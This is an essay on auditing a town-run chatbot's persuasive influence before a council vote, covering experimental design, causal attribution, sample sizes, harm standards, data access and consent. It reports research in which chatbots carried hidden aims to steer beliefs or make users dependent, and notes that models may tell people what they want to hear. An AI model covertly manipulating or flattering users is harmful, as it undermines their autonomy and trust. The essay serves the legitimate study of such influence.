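Two months before the council votes, the town offers residents a chatbot that explains the debate about the test. A university runs the audit, because the council has a stake in the result. The chatbot gives every resident the same two arguments for keeping the test and one of two sound arguments against it. Argument A is that teachers drop the subjects the test leaves out. Argument B is that the results arrive after the school year ends, too late to help the pupils who took it.

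| Week | What happens | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Residents rate the test from 0 to 100 and give their reasons, among questions about roads and libraries | Baseline |
| 1 | Groups A and B discuss the test with the chatbot; a third group chats about library opening hours | Random difference in exposure |
| 5 | Everyone rates the test again, gives reasons, and says where the reasons came from | Lasting effects and awareness |
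| 6 | Researchers explain the experiment and open the full chatbot to everyone | Debriefing |
| 8 | The council votes | |

Comparing groups A and B shows whether residents picked up the argument they were given. But if both arguments reduce support for the test equally, the two groups' ratings will be the same, and the effect will be visible only in comparison with the third group.

Random assignment can still produce lopsided groups by chance. To prevent this, Velez and colleagues sorted participants into 158 blocks of 20 similar people and randomized within each block. The town could form blocks from residents' first ratings and whether they have children at school. Everyone in a household should get the same version, because they will probably talk about it.

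In the follow-up, residents should rate the test and explain their rating before anyone asks about sources, because that question would remind them of the chatbot. Two readers who don't know which group each resident was in then mark which arguments appear in each answer, regardless of wording.

The auditors also have to check the chats to confirm that the chatbot gave the intended argument. Velez and colleagues tested their hidden instruction on participants' earlier messages, aiming for a version that would bring up UBI in 25–55% of conversations, but it later did so in only 3.4%. The town has an easier task because its residents come to the chatbot to discuss the test.

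Finally, the team should preregister its coding rules and analysis plan and report any departures. Velez and colleagues had planned to run one check before exporting any outcome data, but they ran it about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. Readers can take this into account only because the researchers had filed a plan and disclosed the change.

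### How much of an argument's use is due to the chatbot?

Suppose 500 residents in each group answer the follow-up. Argument A appears in 90 answers from group A (18%) and 30 from group B (6%). Because the groups are alike, about 30 people in group A would have made the argument anyway, perhaps after hearing it from a teacher. So exposure added about 60 answers, or 12 percentage points. If seeing the argument never stops anyone from using it, about two thirds of its uses in group A are due to the chatbot, although nobody can tell which of the 90 people used it for that reason.

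Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use "monotonicity" for the assumption that exposure never suppresses the outcome. It could fail here, since a resident who would have complained about neglected subjects might drop the point because it now sounds like something a chatbot would say. If monotonicity fails, two thirds is a minimum, as with the earlier lower limit of 1 − 1/RR. It is also an estimate, and with 500 people per group the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 78%.

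Splitting the groups can raise the minimum, as a formula in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) shows. Imagine that half of each group are parents, and the uses of argument A divide as follows:

| | Uses in group A | Uses in group B | Least number due to the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents | 75 | 5 | 70 |
| Other residents | 15 | 25 | 0 |
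| Everyone | 90 | 30 | 70 |

If these differences aren't due to chance, the chatbot made other residents less likely to use the argument, so monotonicity is false. At least 70 of the 90 uses, or 78%, are then due to exposure. The table also shows why "two thirds" doesn't apply to each person. The probability that the chatbot prompted a particular parent's answer is at least 70 in 75, or 93%, but for someone without children it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Splitting the residents further, say by how long they talked with the chatbot, could change both figures again.

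The audit can also measure influence that people don't report. If only 20 of the 90 people name the chatbot as a source, then at least 40 of the 60 uses it caused came from people who credited something else. The calculation depends only on what people said, so it holds even though they often misremember sources, but it doesn't identify which uses make up the 40.

Once the town opens the chatbot to everyone, random assignment ends, but the experiment remains useful. Suppose the public version gives argument A, 40% of residents use it, and 30% of those users later make the argument, compared with 4% of non-users. The experiment showed that 6% of all residents would make the argument without the chatbot. Non-users account for 2.4 of those 6 percentage points (4% of 60%), so users account for the other 3.6, which means 9% of users would have made the argument anyway. The chatbot is therefore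 responsible for 21 of every 30 users who make the argument, or 70%, again assuming monotonicity. Simply comparing users with non-users would give 26 of every 30, because it assumes that users would otherwise have made the argument only as often as non-users. Tian and Pearl derive this correction for people who choose their own exposure. It works only if the residents who joined the experiment resemble the rest of the town and non-users don't pick up the argument from their neighbours.

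### How many residents would the audit need?

The required number depends mostly on the size of the effect. With *n* people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in SDs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect *d* at the usual 5% significance level, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that four studies in five get there. Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives

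*n* ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Collecting a baseline rating reduces the required sample size, *n*, because much of the variation in people's final ratings comes from differences they started with. If the first and last ratings correlate at *r*, the auditors can multiply *n* by (1 − *r*²).

| Effect | No baseline | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 SD, one open conversation | 120 | 90 | 45 |
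| 0.144 SD, the same effect after fading to 40% | 760 | 570 | 270 |
| 0.034 SD, eight weeks of hidden arguments | 13,600 | 10,200 | 4,900 |

These are the numbers of people in each group who answer the follow-up. Velez and colleagues roughly halved the standard error by using baseline measures, including six earlier ratings of universal basic income. Without those measures, they would have needed about four times as many people to get the same reduction.

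The free-text reasons need a smaller sample than the attitude ratings. About 110 people per group are enough to detect a difference between 18% and 6%. With 500 per group and a correlation of 0.8, the smallest attitude effect the audit could reliably detect is about 0.11 SD, or 2.6 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 24. The town might therefore find clear signs of argument A in residents' reasons but no clear change in their support for the test, even if the argument had changed that support slightly.

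Recruitment may be the hardest part. If people responded at the same rate as the voters Velez and colleagues emailed, 200,000 invitations would bring in fewer than 200 participants. A town council asking about its own schools should get a higher response rate, but it would probably still need to pay people or recruit through schools and libraries. If 81% returned, as in that experiment, the town would need to start with about 620 people per group to end with 500.

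### Could auditors skip the follow-up?

Following hundreds of people for weeks is expensive, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to measure belief change, such as asking people more often during the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built PersuasionTrace, a tool that asks people to rate a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from the AI. They analysed 255 conversations in all. When they grouped 84 people by how their ratings moved, 44 had hardly changed, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's position. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then partly drifted back, ending about 44 points closer.

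An average would hide this split. Ratings after each message could show the town which reply changed a resident's view, but they can't replace the follow-up, because some of the change was already fading before the conversation ended. Moore and colleagues also warn that repeated questions can alter people's answers, for instance by encouraging them to settle on one answer. To test for this, the town could question a random tenth of residents after every reply and check whether their later answers differ from everyone else's.

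Another shortcut is to estimate belief change from the transcript. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as investing or loneliness. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either benign or harmful, such as making the person dependent on it. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then gave four language models each transcript and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second.

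Predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46, but the models predicted the size of the changes poorly. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points. Predicting no change for anybody would have been off by just under 16, the average size of the actual changes. Llama 3.1, given the same information, did worse than that, with an average error of 16.6 points. Adding people's demographic and personality data made no consistent difference.

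Individual errors can cancel out over many conversations, but the models also had consistent biases. Llama overestimated the average change by 2.8 points, several times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about UBI. Existing tests for manipulative language predicted belief change even less well. Of the nine scores that Shen and colleagues tried, eight had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed, and the best had a correlation of only 0.14.

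The cheapest option would be to replace the residents with language models told to act like them. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 391 people in the UK, who read Reddit comments on three topics and rated their own views before and after. Six models each imitated every participant, using that person's demographic details and personality scores.

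When the models also received people's real starting views, five of the six showed no clear overall bias in the final views. Without those starting views, all six failed. They gave too many neutral answers, and their answers shifted more often than people's did but by smaller amounts. They also couldn't predict which comments a person would find convincing (correlations were between −0.04 and 0.02). That is a serious problem for the town, which wants to know which of two arguments is more persuasive.

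Moore and colleagues found that simulated people can also be far too easy to persuade. In one test, a simulated person's rating hardly moved when GPT-5 argued with it, but went from 3 to 92 out of 100 when the persuader repeated a one-sentence assertion. The researchers' own simulator, which tracks beliefs in several premises and updates them with each argument, resisted such assertions. A language model rated it about as humanlike as real participants. But it predicted what real people went on to believe only slightly more accurately than the simpler simulators did. The town could use simulated residents to look for confusing questions before the launch, but it would still need real residents to measure influence.

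### When is influence harmful?

A 12-point rise in the use of a sound argument is not evidence of harm, because residents came to the chatbot for arguments. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that advice is often meant to change beliefs, so anyone claiming harm must identify a bad outcome and connect it to the use of AI. The town could name two such outcomes in advance, that residents might come to believe something false about the test or become less able to give a good reason for the side they oppose. It could measure both with a few extra questions.

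*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a more general standard, based on deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and state their views again. People who disagree about a policy may still accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind. If conversations with an AI move people in the same direction as the poll does, the paper treats that as some evidence that the AI's influence is benign.

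In one study, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six models, which acted as discussion partners and had no instruction to persuade. The conversations covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, while a control group talked about travel. Across the proposals, average changes in people's views after the AI conversations were significantly associated with the changes in the polls, but changes in the control group were not. The six models had similar effects on people's views.

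The deliberative polls had reduced polarization, narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the AI conversations left the gap unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear.

The researchers raise several objections to their own standard. Someone has to choose the briefing materials and experts, and no choice is entirely neutral. The idea of fair deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date. An AI might do better than a poll, for example by mentioning an important fact that the briefing left out, but it would be marked down for this under the standard. Two processes can also move people in the same direction for different reasons, so agreement with a poll doesn't show that the AI persuaded people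 fairly.

An audit that measures an association across 65 proposals could also miss a company slanting its model on a single issue, because one proposal hardly affects the overall result. This matters because 34 of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, a subject in which AI companies have a stake. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences individually and treating those that benefit the company as especially worrying.

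No one has held a deliberative poll on the town's test, but the council could hold a small one. If the people who deliberated came to favour the test more and chatbot users came to favour it less, the auditors should find out why before calling the influence harmful.

A single conversation may also be the wrong thing to judge. Li and colleagues are concerned about harm that builds up over many replies that are each acceptable, such as repeated reassurance that makes other views harder to consider. Averages can hide serious harm to one group, but testing many groups will produce false alarms. The town should therefore decide beforehand which groups to examine, perhaps people with no initial opinion and people who return to the chatbot every week.

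### Getting access to conversations

The town can vary the arguments and read the chats because it runs the chatbot. Auditors who study a commercial chatbot usually can't do either. They can ask people to donate their chat histories, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The chats may also contain private information about friends and relatives who never agreed to share it, so researchers should remove that information or collect only the conversations on the topic they are studying.

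AI companies have far more data. Anthropic's figures on election conversations, which Velez and colleagues cite, come from a privacy-preserving analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude. The analysis also found that 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. This kind of analysis shows how often a subject comes up, but not whether anyone changed their mind. To test that, a company could randomly vary its chatbot's arguments, as Google randomly varied the use of its watermark, and then survey users who had agreed to take part. But the company would be auditing itself and deciding what to publish.

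EU law may soon give outsiders some access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has to meet additional duties by January 2027, including assessing risks to elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that vetted researchers will be able to request data to study such risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Other researchers will get only data that is publicly visible on ChatGPT's interface, which will rarely include private conversations.

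It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these rights cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Even with full access to past conversations, researchers would lack random assignment and a record of what users believed beforehand. They would still have to survey people, or find a time when the company had randomly given users different versions.

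Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watch for more politicized answers. This requires no private data and could reveal a new slant within days, but it wouldn't show whether the slant was changing anyone's views.

### Consent and debriefing

If residents knew which argument the researchers were tracking, they might mention it more often, or avoid it. The town can withhold that detail without lying. The consent form can say that different people will receive different arguments, that the chatbot may influence their views, and that researchers will read the chats and ask about local issues later. The form should also say who will see the data. Council staff should receive only totals, since a resident may not want the council to know what she thinks of its schools.

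Participants need more protection when a chatbot has a hidden aim. Shen and colleagues' ethics board approved their study as authorized deception. The researchers excluded extreme topics such as self-harm, and at the end they told participants the chatbot's hidden aim and let them ask questions.

In the town, debriefing has to come after the follow-up but before the vote, so that residents can reconsider before writing to the council. Warnings failed in the co-writing experiment, which suggests that an announcement alone may not be enough. The debriefing should therefore include the argument each resident didn't see, as well as the two in favour of the test. It should also let residents withdraw their data once they know what the researchers were studying.
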